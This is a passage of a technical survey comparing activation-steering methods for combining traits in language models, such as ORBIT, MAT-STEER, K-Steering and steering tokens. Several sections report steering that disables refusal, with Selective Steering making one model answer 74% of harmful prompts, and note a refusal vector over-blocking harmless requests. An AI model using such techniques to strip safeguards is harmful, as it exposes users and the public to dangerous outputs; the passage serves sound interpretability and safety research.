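A second group of methods replaces addition with rotation, which turns an activation without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring rotation. First, recent models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescale each activation to a standard size before every attention and MLP block, so doubling an activation's length doesn't change the next block's input. Information therefore seems to lie in the activation's direction. Second, activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a steering strength that suits one layer may be far too weak or too strong for another.

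Rotation needs a plane, and Vu and Nguyen build one from two axes. They compute a difference in means at two points in every layer and choose the direction that is most similar, on average, to all the others. This is the first axis, b₁. The second, b₂, is the main way in which the directions vary from layer to layer, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in this plane, rotating it to the angle θ gives

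h' = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, if the rotated part of the activation is p = (3,4), its length is 5. Rotating it to θ = 0° gives (5,0), and rotating it to 90° gives (0,5). The rest of the activation stays the same. Once lengths are fixed, addition and directional ablation are both special cases of rotation. Adding a vector turns the activation part of the way towards that vector, and ablation turns the activation to 90°.

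Vu and Nguyen tested this on refusal, in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. As they moved θ around the circle in steps of 10°, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models. Even though rotation kept the length constant, the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 often became incoherent, which Vu and Nguyen attribute to other features that lie in the same plane. Rotating only the activations that already pointed towards refusal kept the text much closer to normal.

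The formula preserves length, although Dang and Ngo (2026) argue in *Selective Steering* that it does not. They point out that it changes most activations at θ = 0°, where a rotation should change nothing. But θ is the angle at which the activation ends up, not the angle through which it turns. At θ = 0°, the example's (3,4) becomes (5,0), which has the same length.

Their method rotates every activation by the same angle, but only in layers where the positive and negative examples fall on opposite sides of zero. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it made the model answer 74.0% of harmful prompts harmfully, compared with 13.5% for Angular Steering and 39.4% for the version that rotates only some activations. This is a reason to choose layers carefully, but the improvement can't come from restoring the activations' length, because the other two methods hadn't changed it.

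### How ORBIT rotates towards several traits

Angular Steering handles one trait. If an engineer rotates an activation towards one trait and then towards another, the second rotation can undo the first. ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, uses a single rotation for all the traits:

1. For each trait, build a plane. Its first axis, b, is the difference in means scaled to length 1. Its second is the main direction in which the contrast pairs still differ from one another.
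2. Put the axes of all the planes together and compute an orthonormal basis for the space they span, meaning a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two traits give a subspace of up to four dimensions.
3. For each token, compute the projection of the activation on each trait's axis, s = h·b, and a gate g = max(0, −s). The gate is zero if the activation already points towards the trait, and it grows as the activation points further away.
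4. Multiply each trait's axis by its gate, add the results and scale the sum to length 1. This is the target direction, t.
5. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside. Replace the inside part with a vector of the same length that points along t, and leave the outside part alone.

A two-dimensional example, using only the first axis of each plane, shows how this deals with opposed traits. Suppose the axes are (1,0) and (−0.45, 0.893), as before, and the part of the activation inside the subspace is (−1,−2). Its projections onto the axes are −1 and −1.34, so both traits need steering, and the gates are 1 and 1.34. The weighted sum of the axes is (0.40, 1.19), so the target direction is about (0.32, 0.95). Scaling this to the original part's length of 2.24 gives about (0.71, 2.12), whose projections, 0.71 and 1.57, are both positive.

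Adding the two unit vectors at strength 1 would have given (−0.45, −1.11), with both projections still negative. But the rotation changes the activation much more, even though it preserves length. It moves the activation by 4.46, twice the length of the part it replaces, whereas the addition moves it by 1.05.

ORBIT needs no training, only averages, one matrix decomposition for each set of traits, and a few multiplications per token. An engineer suppresses a trait by reversing the sign of its axis.

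### When one of the traits is already there

The gates are meant to leave a trait alone when the activation already points towards it, but they do so only if every other gate is also zero. Suppose two traits don't conflict and have axes (1,0) and (0,1), and the activation is (2,−1). The first trait is present, so its gate is 0. The second has a gate of 1, so the target is (0,1). ORBIT then replaces the whole activation with (0, 2.24), and the first trait's projection falls from 2 to 0.

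The loss is greater when the traits are opposed. On the earlier axes, the activation (2, −1) has projections of 2 and −1.79. Only the second gate is positive, so the rotation moves the activation to (−1.01, 2.00). The first trait's projection falls from 2 to −1.01 because a zero gate removes a trait from the target, but the rotation can still change its projection.

Ghasemi and colleagues mention that the subspace may shrink to one trait's plane, which would limit the damage, but their full algorithm doesn't include this step. Even turning only the component along the second axis, from −1.79 to 1.79, would leave the first trait with a projection of 0.39 instead of 2.

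In practice the loss may be smaller. ORBIT acts on the rescaled copy of the activation that each attention or MLP part takes as input, so the residual stream keeps the original. It also acts twice in every layer. If the first trait has become negative in the stream by the next point where ORBIT acts, its gate is positive there. ORBIT might then alternate between steering towards each trait across the layers, which could work well enough, although the formula doesn't ensure it. A simple remedy would be to give traits that are already present some weight in the target.

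### How much of the gain comes from rotation

Rotation only redirects the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, so it has little effect when that part is small. ORBIT therefore has an optional additive boost, applied after the rotation. For each trait, the boost adds the difference in means, projected onto the trait's plane and multiplied by the gate and a strength coefficient. The plane's first axis already points along the difference in means, so the projection changes nothing and the boost is ordinary CAA with a gate.

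Ghasemi and colleagues varied the boost in Qwen 2.5 7B and averaged the results over all pairs of five traits, including humour, empathy and deception.

| Boost strength | Trait score (0–10) | Coherence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rotation only) | 2.43 | 86.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.99 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 82.2 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 56.6 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 30.5 |

In the same experiment, CAA at strength 0, which is no steering, scored 2.13 with a coherence of 92.9. Rotation alone raised the trait score by 0.30, and the boost at strength 1 raised it by another 1.08, so more than three quarters of the gain came from addition. The boost also removes the guarantee of constant vector length, and at strength 2 the text began to lose coherence, as it does with CAA. ORBIT still tolerates strong addition better than CAA, whose coherence had already fallen to 45.8 at strength 1. The rotation, the gate or both could be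 responsible.

In a separate test, Ghasemi and colleagues examined whether the shared subspace matters or whether separate rotations would do as well. They combined single-trait rotations in Llama 3.2 3B by summing them, averaging them or applying them one after another. For empathy and sycophancy, none of these combinations raised sycophancy above 2.00, from 1.94 without steering. ORBIT raised it to 3.44 and raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75. They credit the shared subspace, but if the ORBIT run included the boost, the boost would be an obvious alternative explanation, because the simpler combinations had none.

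The result for the concise and expert tones is more informative, because their vectors oppose each other and geometry ought to help most there. The average of the two trait scores was 6.63 without steering, 6.91 with averaged rotations and 7.03 with ORBIT. All the scores in both tests are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests 16 answers per method. If so, ORBIT's lead over averaging is a total of four points from the judge on concision across 16 answers, which could easily be chance. ORBIT also beat CAA in most of the larger benchmark runs, but those runs tested the complete method, including the boost.

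### Matrices that depend on the activation

A fixed steering vector can't adapt to conflicts that arise only on certain prompts, such as a request for a cruel joke. Multiplying the activation by a matrix produces a different steering vector for each prompt, and a formula can supply the matrix without training.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use this to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing ordinary ones. They change the activation to

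h' = h + λΔPh

where λ is the strength. The matrix P comes from activations on benign prompts. Sheng and colleagues find the directions in which those activations have almost no component, known as the null space, and P keeps only what lies along them. If all benign activations looked like (3,0) or (5,0), P would keep only the second number. A benign prompt would then give (0,0) and get no push, while a harmful prompt at (4,2) would give (0,2). The matrix Δ turns what is left into the usual refusal vector. Real activations rarely have components of exactly zero, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest ones as zero, and benign prompts still get a slight push.

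In Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer raised the share of jailbreak attempts that failed from 48% to 92%, while the average score on four tests of usefulness hardly changed (67.1 before, 67.3 after). The plain refusal vector stopped every attempt but cut usefulness to 29.1. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were similar. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) later found that AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off than that paper's own method, which uses a single gate for each token, especially on Qwen 2.5 7B.

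The matrix Δ, which Sheng and colleagues describe as learned, is as training-free as ORBIT, because ridge regression, a standard form of curve fitting, gives it by a formula without gradient descent. In their experiments, they steer one trait and protect one kind of prompt. Protecting a second trait would require collecting activations on prompts where that trait should not change, and the more such prompts there are, the fewer directions remain free for steering.

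Conceptors use matrices to combine traits directly. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) developed them for an older kind of network, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applied them to steering. A conceptor describes the directions along which a set of activations varies. If R is their covariance matrix, I the identity matrix and a an adjustable constant, the conceptor is

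C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

Multiplying an activation by C keeps most of its components along high-variance directions and shrinks the rest. With a = 1, the activation keeps 90% of its component along a direction with variance 9, and 9% of its component along a direction with variance 0.1.

Two conceptors can be combined with formulas that behave roughly like logical AND, OR and NOT. OR adds the two traits' covariance matrices, R₁ and R₂, as if the examples of both traits had been pooled. AND combines them as (R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹)⁻¹. It keeps 82% of a direction that has variance 9 for both traits, but only 9% of a direction that has variance 9 for one trait and 0.1 for the other.

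Overlap between traits is usually seen as a problem, but AND depends on it. Two traits that vary along entirely different directions are the easiest to combine by addition, but AND leaves almost nothing of either. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) chose two test pairs with this limit in mind. Political leaning and sentiment overlap little, while views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights overlap more. The tests used multiple-choice questions on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, so they don't show whether a long answer would display both traits. Conceptor methods also need no training, because computing and combining conceptors takes only covariances and matrix inverses.

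### Methods that fit something after all

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, found that a CAA vector for corrigibility worked in Qwen 2.5 7B but raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 28.7% to 45.0%. They first tried a simple geometric repair, subtracting the vector's component along the refusal direction. This did not fully restore safety in Qwen, and it weakened the intended trait in Llama 3.1 8B.

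OPIUM looks for a different vector of the same length. The idea is that many directions can produce the same behaviour, so one of them may lack the side effect. Let z(v) be the last token's activation at some later layer when the model runs with vector v. For an original vector v_A, OPIUM minimises

‖z(v) − z(v_A)‖² + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖²

The first term preserves the original vector's effect on prompts where it works. On prompts where the original vector fails, the second term pulls the model back towards its unsteered behaviour, which is safer. OPIUM starts at v_A, takes a gradient step, rescales the vector to its original length and repeats. The search needs only 32 prompts of each kind and finishes in minutes. This is learned steering because it fits a vector by gradient descent, although the paper calls it "training-free".

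The new vectors kept the intended trait and brought harmful compliance back to about the unsteered level. Results were more mixed when Aravindan and colleagues used the method to stop a refusal vector from blocking harmless requests. In Qwen, the refusal vector cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless prompts fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. OPIUM raised full answers to 61.3%, but harmful compliance rose back to 27.5%. In Llama, OPIUM's results were about halfway between those of no steering and the full refusal vector on both measures. Halving the strength of the original vector might have done the same, but the comparison does not include a half-strength vector.

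The second term could use another trait's vector instead of 0, which would make OPIUM a way to merge two traits, but the experiments always use the unsteered model there. Aravindan and colleagues also expect problems when the side effect and the intended trait are hard to separate. For example, if a vector makes a model answer in German, pulling its refusals back towards those of the unsteered model may also return them to English.

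In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe and colleagues steer the Big Five traits at successive layers. Each vector shifts later activations, so they build the vectors in order to allow for this. They fit the first, a linear probe, to about 10,000 labelled examples. They fit each later probe to a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts. This steering is also learned, and it takes far more data than ORBIT, which uses at most 150 contrast pairs per tone.

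Hoppe and colleagues then steered Llama 3 8B towards high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, with each trait scored from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is to a language model, and lower is better.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Probes fitted separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
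| Probes fitted in order | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Fitted in order, random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Fitting the probes in order made a large difference to all three traits and roughly halved the perplexity. But the traits barely moved when the layers were chosen at random, so the order of fitting explains only part of the effect.

The results support the diagnosis that extracting vectors separately causes interference, but the remedy depends on training. Random pushes along the first vector affect positive and negative examples alike, so they cancel out of a difference in means at the layer where they occur. But they make a probe less accurate if it relies on the first vector's direction, so fitting the probe moves the second vector away from the first.

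## The view that combining traits has to be learned

Plain addition gives every token the same push, and ORBIT's gates vary the push only by a fixed formula. Researchers who favour learned steering argue that the right push also depends on the word and its context. If so, an engineer has to fit the combining rule to examples instead of writing it in advance.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A model steered only to be helpful may accept the premise that immigration has done harm, while one steered only to be unbiased may decline to answer. When they steered Qwen 2.5 towards both traits by applying the same push to every token, helpfulness dominated and the answer became more biased. They say the word "harmed" needs a correction for bias, but "how", "has" and "the" don't.

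### Gates that learn where to push

The method, MAT-STEER, adds Σ Gₜ(h)θₜ to each activation h, where θₜ is the vector for trait t. The learned gate Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜh + bₜ) sets how much of that vector a token receives, which is 88% if wₜh + bₜ is 2 and 12% if it is −2. MAT-STEER edits the activations of the question's tokens at one layer (layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B), so the gates depend on what the user wrote and not on the answer as it develops.

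ORBIT uses the same axis to measure how much of a trait is missing and to steer towards it. MAT-STEER learns wₜ and θₜ separately, so it can detect bias along one direction and correct it along another. Using separate directions may be useful, because Li and colleagues found that the direction that best separated true answers from false ones wasn't the best one for steering.

Training starts from recorded activations for each trait, some from answers that show it (positive) and some from answers that don't (negative). The method edits the negative activations and compares them with the positive ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. For positive activations p and edited negative activations q, the loss is

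mean k(p, p′) + mean k(q, q′) − 2 · mean k(p, q)

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/8) is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The loss is 0 when both groups have the same distribution.

Suppose each activation were a single number, and the positive activations were −3 and 3 while the edited ones were 0 and 0. Both groups average 0, so comparing their means would show no difference, but the loss is 0.86. A gated vector can correct a difference in spread because it moves some activations further than others, whereas a constant vector shifts them all equally.

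The positive and negative answers can come from different prompts, which helps when nobody has collected matched pairs for a trait. The comparison also happens at the layer where the steering acts, so training needs only recorded activations and no backward pass through the language model.

Nguyen and colleagues add three penalties to this loss:

- The preservation penalty is the sum of Gₜ(h)² over positive activations. It keeps a gate nearly closed on text that already shows the trait.
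- The sparsity penalty is the sum of |Gₜ(h)| over negative activations. It puts a price on steering even where the trait is missing, so a gate opens only if this improves the match enough.
- The orthogonality penalty is the sum of the squared cosine similarities between the vectors. It discourages them from pointing the same way or opposite ways.

They describe the sparsity penalty as a limit on how many vectors act on a token. In the formula, however, the penalty applies to each gate only on the negative examples of that gate's own trait, so it doesn't directly stop the bias gate from opening on toxic text. The σ function also never reaches exactly 0, so a gate's value can get very close to 0 but the gate never closes completely.

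Finally, the method rescales the edited activation to its original length, so only its direction changes, as in the rotation methods. Unlike them, MAT-STEER learns which way to turn the activation.

### What the ablations suggest about conflict

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by leaving parts out and scoring Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA.

| Version | TruthfulQA score |
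|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91 |
| Matching loss only | 53.82 |
| Matching loss and orthogonality | 54.37 |
| Matching loss and preservation | 55.48 |
| Matching loss and sparsity | 56.73 |
| Full method without preservation | 57.37 |
| Full method without sparsity | 58.08 |
| Full method without orthogonality | 59.69 |
| Full method without rescaling | 59.88 |
| Full method | 61.94 |

Removing the orthogonality penalty lowers performance by 2.3 points, compared with 3.9 for sparsity and 4.6 for preservation. Orthogonality also helps the least when each penalty is used alone. This suggests that combined steering does more harm by changing activations that don't need it than by using vectors that point against each other. If so, making the vectors perpendicular fixes the smaller problem, which would fit the weak link Zeng and colleagues found between angle and success.

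The ablation is only indirect evidence about conflict between traits, though, because it measures only truthfulness. Steering activations that are already fine would harm a model even if truthfulness were the only target, so the benefit of the preservation penalty may have little to do with other traits. The orthogonality penalty might also help more with toxicity or bias, which the ablation doesn't measure. And the test set has only about 400 questions, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

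The gates seem to pick out the right trait. Nguyen and colleagues ran the trained system on 100 toxic and 100 neutral samples from ParaDetox, a dataset they hadn't used for training. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on the toxic samples and 0.08 on the neutral ones, while the gates for the other traits stayed at 0.14 and 0.12. Steering changed an average of 3.9 tokens per toxic sample and 0.6 per neutral sample, and it turned 86% of the toxic samples neutral.

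Toxic sentences are an easy case because only one gate has to open. In the immigration question, the gates for helpfulness and bias might both open on "harmed". MAT-STEER would then add the two vectors, as plain addition does, and they could still cancel each other. Learned gates avoid conflict mainly when the traits need correcting on different tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared their gates with simpler ways of choosing which tokens to steer. Steering every token scored 58.09 on TruthfulQA, and using the gates scored 61.94. They label these results as Llama 3.1 8B, but the unsteered scores match those they report elsewhere for Qwen 2.5 7B. The comparison may therefore mix two models, and it adds little to the ablation.

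### Steering by the gradient of a classifier

MAT-STEER still uses one fixed vector per trait. K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, computes a new direction for each activation. It trains one small neural network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to tell from an activation which of K traits a text shows. The network gives each trait a score. To steer, the method calculates which change to the activation would most quickly raise the scores of the wanted traits and lower those of the unwanted ones:

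L(h) = −(mean score of wanted traits) + (mean score of unwanted traits)

h' = h − α∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) lists how much L changes with each number in h. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same at every activation, and K-Steering would reduce to an ordinary steering vector. With a nonlinear classifier, the gradient varies with the activation. Suppose the score for the wanted trait is max(0, h₁) + max(0, h₁ + h₂). At (1,−2), only the first term is above zero, and the direction that raises the score fastest is (1,0). At (2.5,−2), both terms are above zero, and the direction is (2,1).

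Oozeer and colleagues present this as a way to avoid assuming that traits combine by addition. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single step towards two traits is still the average of two directions, one for each trait. These directions suit the current activation better than fixed vectors would, but they partly cancel if they oppose each other at that activation.

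They also average L over all the tokens, and suggest that this lets the steering take account of the whole text. But by the formula, the gradient for each token depends only on that token's activation, so context affects the steering only through the information attention has already added to that activation. The same is true of MAT-STEER's gates.

The iterative version of K-Steering departs further from simple addition. It takes several steps, recomputing the gradient and shrinking the step size by a constant factor after each one. In the example, a step of size 1.5 moves the activation from (1,−2) to (2.5,−2). The direction is now (2,1), so a second step of half the size moves it to (4,−1.25). A single long step would have continued along (1,0) and left the second number at −2.

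Oozeer and colleagues tried this in Llama 3.2 3B, steering towards arguments from data and away from straw-man arguments. With small steps, results kept improving up to ten steps, the most they tried. Medium steps worked best after a few repetitions, and large ones soon made the text incoherent. On other pairs of styles, several small steps at one layer did about as well as one step at every layer. Each extra step requires another forward and backward pass through the classifier, but the classifier is tiny compared with the language model.

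The classifier may also learn conflicts between traits that are compatible. Each training answer is labelled with only one trait, so the classifier learns what separates an expert answer from a concise one. A direction that raises the "expert" score could therefore lower the "concise" score. Nguyen and colleagues' matching loss avoids this problem because it compares positive and negative examples separately for each trait.

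### Removing a trait by reflection

To remove a trait, K-Steering can reflect the activation instead of taking small steps. If v is the gradient of the unwanted trait's score, then

h' = h − 2(h·v / ‖v‖²)v

Directional ablation uses the same formula without the factor of 2. With v = (3,0), ablation moves (1,1) to (0,1), while reflection moves it to (−1,1), on the far side of the boundary. Reflection has no gate, so it also flips activations that already point away from the trait. It would move (−1,1) to (1,1), and so can add the trait it is meant to remove.

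The results depended on the kind of trait. In Llama 3.2 3B, reflection beat directional ablation on six of ten debate styles, such as appeals to data and shifting the burden of proof. It did not beat ablation on any of six conversational tones, and it was much worse at removing the expert tone (0.43 against 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1). Each tone may be close enough to a single direction that a nonlinear classifier adds little.

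### When addition does as well

In the main experiments, which used one step at one layer, K-Steering usually beat averaged CAA vectors. Oozeer and colleagues then applied both methods at every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, using six pairs of debate styles, with one wanted and one unwanted style in each pair. A language model judged whether the style had changed and how strongly, and incoherent answers scored zero. Each method won on two pairs, and they tied on the other two. CAA scored slightly higher on average, at 0.78 against 0.75, and Oozeer and colleagues conclude there is "no clear winner".

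One possible explanation is that later layers partly undo a change made at a single layer, which Oozeer and colleagues mention as a reason to steer at many layers. If K-Steering's directions are harder to undo, they would help most when steering at only one layer, and plain vectors could match them when applied at every layer. Six combinations in one small model can't establish this explanation, but they show that a nonlinear classifier isn't always necessary.

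How Oozeer and colleagues measured success may also have favoured K-Steering in the one-layer tests. They scored each method with a second classifier of the same design, trained on the model's final layer. K-Steering works by raising one classifier's scores, so it may also raise a similar classifier's scores without changing the text as much. As a check, they asked a language model to judge the text for the combinations where the classifier showed the widest gaps between the two methods. The language model agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases, which is modest support given that these should have been the clearest.

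### Learning separate subspaces

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give each trait several directions instead of one. Their method, MSRS, averages the activations for each trait and finds the main directions the averages share. For each trait in turn, it then removes whatever the shared directions and the earlier traits already cover, and keeps the main directions that remain. A complex trait gets more directions than a simple one. The shared directions may partly reflect what all text has in common, because the averages come from raw activations rather than from contrasts.

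Up to this point the procedure needs no gradient descent. Training then fits the edit

h' = h + Rᵀ diag(m(h)) (Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are the directions, so Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along them, and Wh + b gives the target coordinates. A small network computes the mask m(h), which sets how far each coordinate moves towards its target. For instance, if a coordinate is 2, its target is 5 and its mask value is 0.5, it moves to 3.5. The loss adds two terms to the SFT loss. One keeps R close to the directions found at the start, and the other encourages the mask to use only the shared directions and those of the relevant trait.

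Jiang and colleagues compared this with training all the traits in a single space. In Llama 3 8B, separating the traits raised average performance on TruthfulQA from 39.6 to 42.5 and the refusal score on harmful requests from 0.451 to 0.529. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias, did not improve. Results were best when the traits shared about 20% to 40% of the directions.

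Jiang and colleagues also tested MAT-STEER independently and got less favourable results than Nguyen and colleagues reported. In Llama 3 8B, MAT-STEER improved truthfulness more than CAA did, but it lowered the refusal score from 0.491 to 0.420, while CAA left it almost unchanged. In Qwen 2 7B, MAT-STEER raised refusal slightly more than CAA did. In both models, it did worse than CAA on following instructions. Jiang and colleagues may have tuned MAT-STEER less carefully than their own method, but the results suggest that learned gates don't reliably beat fixed vectors.

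### Learning a token that means "and"

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) learn steering tokens for the model's input instead of learning changes to its activations. Their method is closer to prompting than to the other methods here, but it directly tests whether a model can learn to combine traits.

The method adds a new token for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or using 10 to 50 words. One copy of the model sees a question with a written instruction, and a second copy sees the question followed by the new token. Training adjusts only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, until the second copy's next-token probabilities match the first's. The method then freezes the behaviour tokens and trains one more token, placed between them to join them, on pairs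 of behaviours, using the same comparison with written instructions.

To test whether the joining token generalised, Radevski and colleagues left 4 of their 15 behaviours out of its training. They then measured how often Qwen3 8B met every demand in combinations that included those behaviours.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tokens with nothing between them | 62.1% | 33.2% |
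| Behaviour tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Behaviour tokens joined by the learned token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| CAA | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The first three rows use the same behaviour tokens, so the differences come from how each method joins them. This is good evidence that a model can learn a way of combining demands that also works for demands that were absent when it learned to combine. Combinations of three are harder still, because the joining token was trained only on pairs.

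The CAA result is much weaker evidence about adding vectors. The steered answers scored only 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the steering had broken the text, and a constant vector is a poor way to hit an exact word count. Kang and colleagues had much more success combining vectors for language and brevity.

Radevski and colleagues also penalise overlap between the joining token and the behaviour tokens. In Qwen3 4B, the penalty raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 55.2% to 70.8% when the joining token started as a copy of the word "and". When the token started from zero, the penalty raised accuracy only from 66.9% to 69.1%, and some other settings of the penalty did worse than no penalty. As in MAT-STEER, forcing representations apart can help, but how much depends heavily on the rest of the training.

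### Which methods need retraining for a new trait

Ghasemi and colleagues' objection that learned methods need retraining for each new trait applies most clearly to MAT-STEER. During training, each negative activation passes through all the gates and vectors at once, and the orthogonality penalty compares every pair of vectors. Adding a behaviour therefore means recomputing every vector, as Radevski and colleagues point out. An engineer could freeze the old vectors and fit only the new one, but Nguyen and colleagues don't test this.

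However, retraining need not do much harm. When Nguyen and colleagues added a fourth dataset of science questions, MAT-STEER's average score on the original three fell by only 0.32 points. Retraining also takes little compute, because the method trains a few thousand numbers per trait on recorded activations. Collecting good and bad examples of the new trait may well take longer, but plain difference in means needs those too.

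MSRS has the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues find the directions once for each model and set of traits, and a new trait can change the shared directions as well as add its own. For three traits in Llama 3 8B, they estimate about 15 minutes to find the directions and another half hour of training on one GPU. That time matters little for a product with fixed traits, but it matters more for a service where users keep adding their own.

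The objection is only partly right for K-Steering. Oozeer and colleagues say that behaviours can be combined without retraining, and this is true of traits the classifier was trained on. If it was trained on ten debate styles, an engineer can choose any mixture of them and which ones to avoid. But the classifier has one output per trait, so adding an eleventh style requires a new output and further training.

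The objection largely doesn't apply to steering tokens. Radevski and colleagues trained a new token for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and used it in Qwen3 14B with the old joining token unchanged. In combinations of three behaviours, the model met every demand 76.3% of the time with the tokens, against 70.6% with written instructions. However, training each new token takes a lot of computation. It requires two passes through 50,000 examples, with gradients running back through the whole language model, whereas MAT-STEER needs only recorded activations from one layer.

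The joining token also became unreliable as the combinations grew. With four behaviours, accuracy fell to 53.5%, below the 64.4% for written instructions, and reordering the tokens could change a combination's accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points. Using the tokens and the written instructions together raised accuracy to 67.5% and reduced the effect of order to 25.5 points.

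## How large the joint gains are, and how they shrink as traits are added

When a method steers several traits at once, the average score can rise while one of the traits falls. Suppose a model scores 4 out of 10 for both warmth and brevity, and steering towards both moves warmth to 8 and brevity to 3. The average rises from 4 to 5.5, but the answers get longer.

To catch such cases, Ghasemi and colleagues use a measure called geometric gain. For K traits, it multiplies the sizes of the K changes together and takes the Kth root. The result is given a positive sign only if every trait improved, and a negative sign otherwise. The changes of +4 and −1 in the example give a geometric gain of −2. If brevity had risen by 1, the gain would be +2. Two rises of 2.5 have the same average as rises of 4 and 1 but a higher geometric gain, +2.5, because they are balanced. Negative values are harder to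 interpret. If warmth had risen by 6, to 10, the geometric gain would have dropped to −2.45, even though warmth improved more and brevity fell by the same amount.

A simpler measure is the share of targeted traits that improved, averaged over answers. If steering towards two traits improves both traits in one answer, one trait in a second and neither in a third, the average share is 50%. A method that always improved warmth and never improved brevity would also score 50%, so with two traits this figure can mean that only one of them ever improves.

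### Addition, K-Steering and ORBIT on two benchmarks

Oozeer and colleagues built the ToneBank benchmark to test K-Steering, their classifier-based method. It has 1,184 questions that suit an answer in any of six tones. Ghasemi and colleagues use five of them to test ORBIT, their rotation method: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. They also built a second benchmark, TraitFactory. Its 1,077 questions, such as ethical dilemmas and requests for advice, are meant to bring out the answerer's personality. TraitFactory covers 13 traits, and the main tests use deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. GPT-4o-Mini wrote the questions for both benchmarks.

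Ghasemi and colleagues steered three models towards each trait, each pair and each triple from every set of five traits. GPT-4o-Mini then scored the answers from 0 to 10 on each targeted trait. The table gives the geometric gain for one, two and three traits.

| Model and benchmark | Addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ToneBank | 2.52, 0.44, −0.13 | 1.24, −0.12, −0.06 | 2.76, 0.81, 0.02 |
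| Llama 3.2 3B, TraitFactory | 2.30, 0.49, 0.11 | 1.09, 0.22, 0.00 | 4.36, 2.32, 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ToneBank | 3.31, 1.18, −0.02 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 3.30, 1.42, 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TraitFactory | 2.84, 0.23, 0.06 | 0.93, 0.00, 0.00 | 3.13, 1.29, 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToneBank | 2.54, 0.26, −0.07 | 0.53, −0.03, −1.01 | 2.94, 0.92, 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TraitFactory | 1.83, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.79, −0.40, 0.01 | 2.52, 1.67, 1.22 |

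ORBIT's gain shrinks with each added trait in all six rows, and is almost zero with three tones in the smallest model. The gain from addition usually shrinks faster, and is slightly negative with three tones in every model.

With three tones, addition has a higher mean score than ORBIT in Qwen (5.62 against 5.59) and in Llama 3.1 8B (5.74 against 5.65). But addition's geometric gain is negative in both models, while ORBIT's is positive, so addition probably raised some tones at the expense of others, which the mean scores don't reflect.

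ORBIT does this too, but less. An average gain can be positive even when some combinations fail, so ORBIT's positive gains don't confirm, as Ghasemi and colleagues claim, that all the targeted traits improve together. For Llama 3.2 3B, they also report the change in whichever trait did worst. With three tones, that trait fell by 0.99 points under both ORBIT and addition. With three TraitFactory traits, it rose by 0.24 under ORBIT and fell by 0.14 under addition.

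The share of traits improved shows the dominance more clearly. On ToneBank in the same model, addition improved 95% of the targeted traits when there was one, 49% when there were two and 35% when there were three. That is about one improved trait per answer, however many were targeted. ORBIT improved 97%, 55% and 48%, or 0.97, 1.10 and 1.44 traits per answer. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's text and table differ. For two TraitFactory traits in this model, the table gives 81% for ORBIT and 42% for addition, while the text gives 57% and 32%.

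Part of the shrinkage may come from the judge. Each tone appears in as many pairs as any other tone, and in as many triples, so the average score without steering should be the same for one, two or three tones. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, that average was 3.80 for one tone, 5.06 for two and 5.22 for three, which left less room for steering to improve the score. The judge rates all the targeted traits in a single request, and it may give higher scores when the request names several.

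With only one trait, the geometric gain should equal the ordinary rise in score, but for ORBIT on TraitFactory in this model the geometric gain is 4.36 and the ordinary rise is 2.56. The two columns may come from different samples of answers. The downward trend is easier to trust than the individual values.

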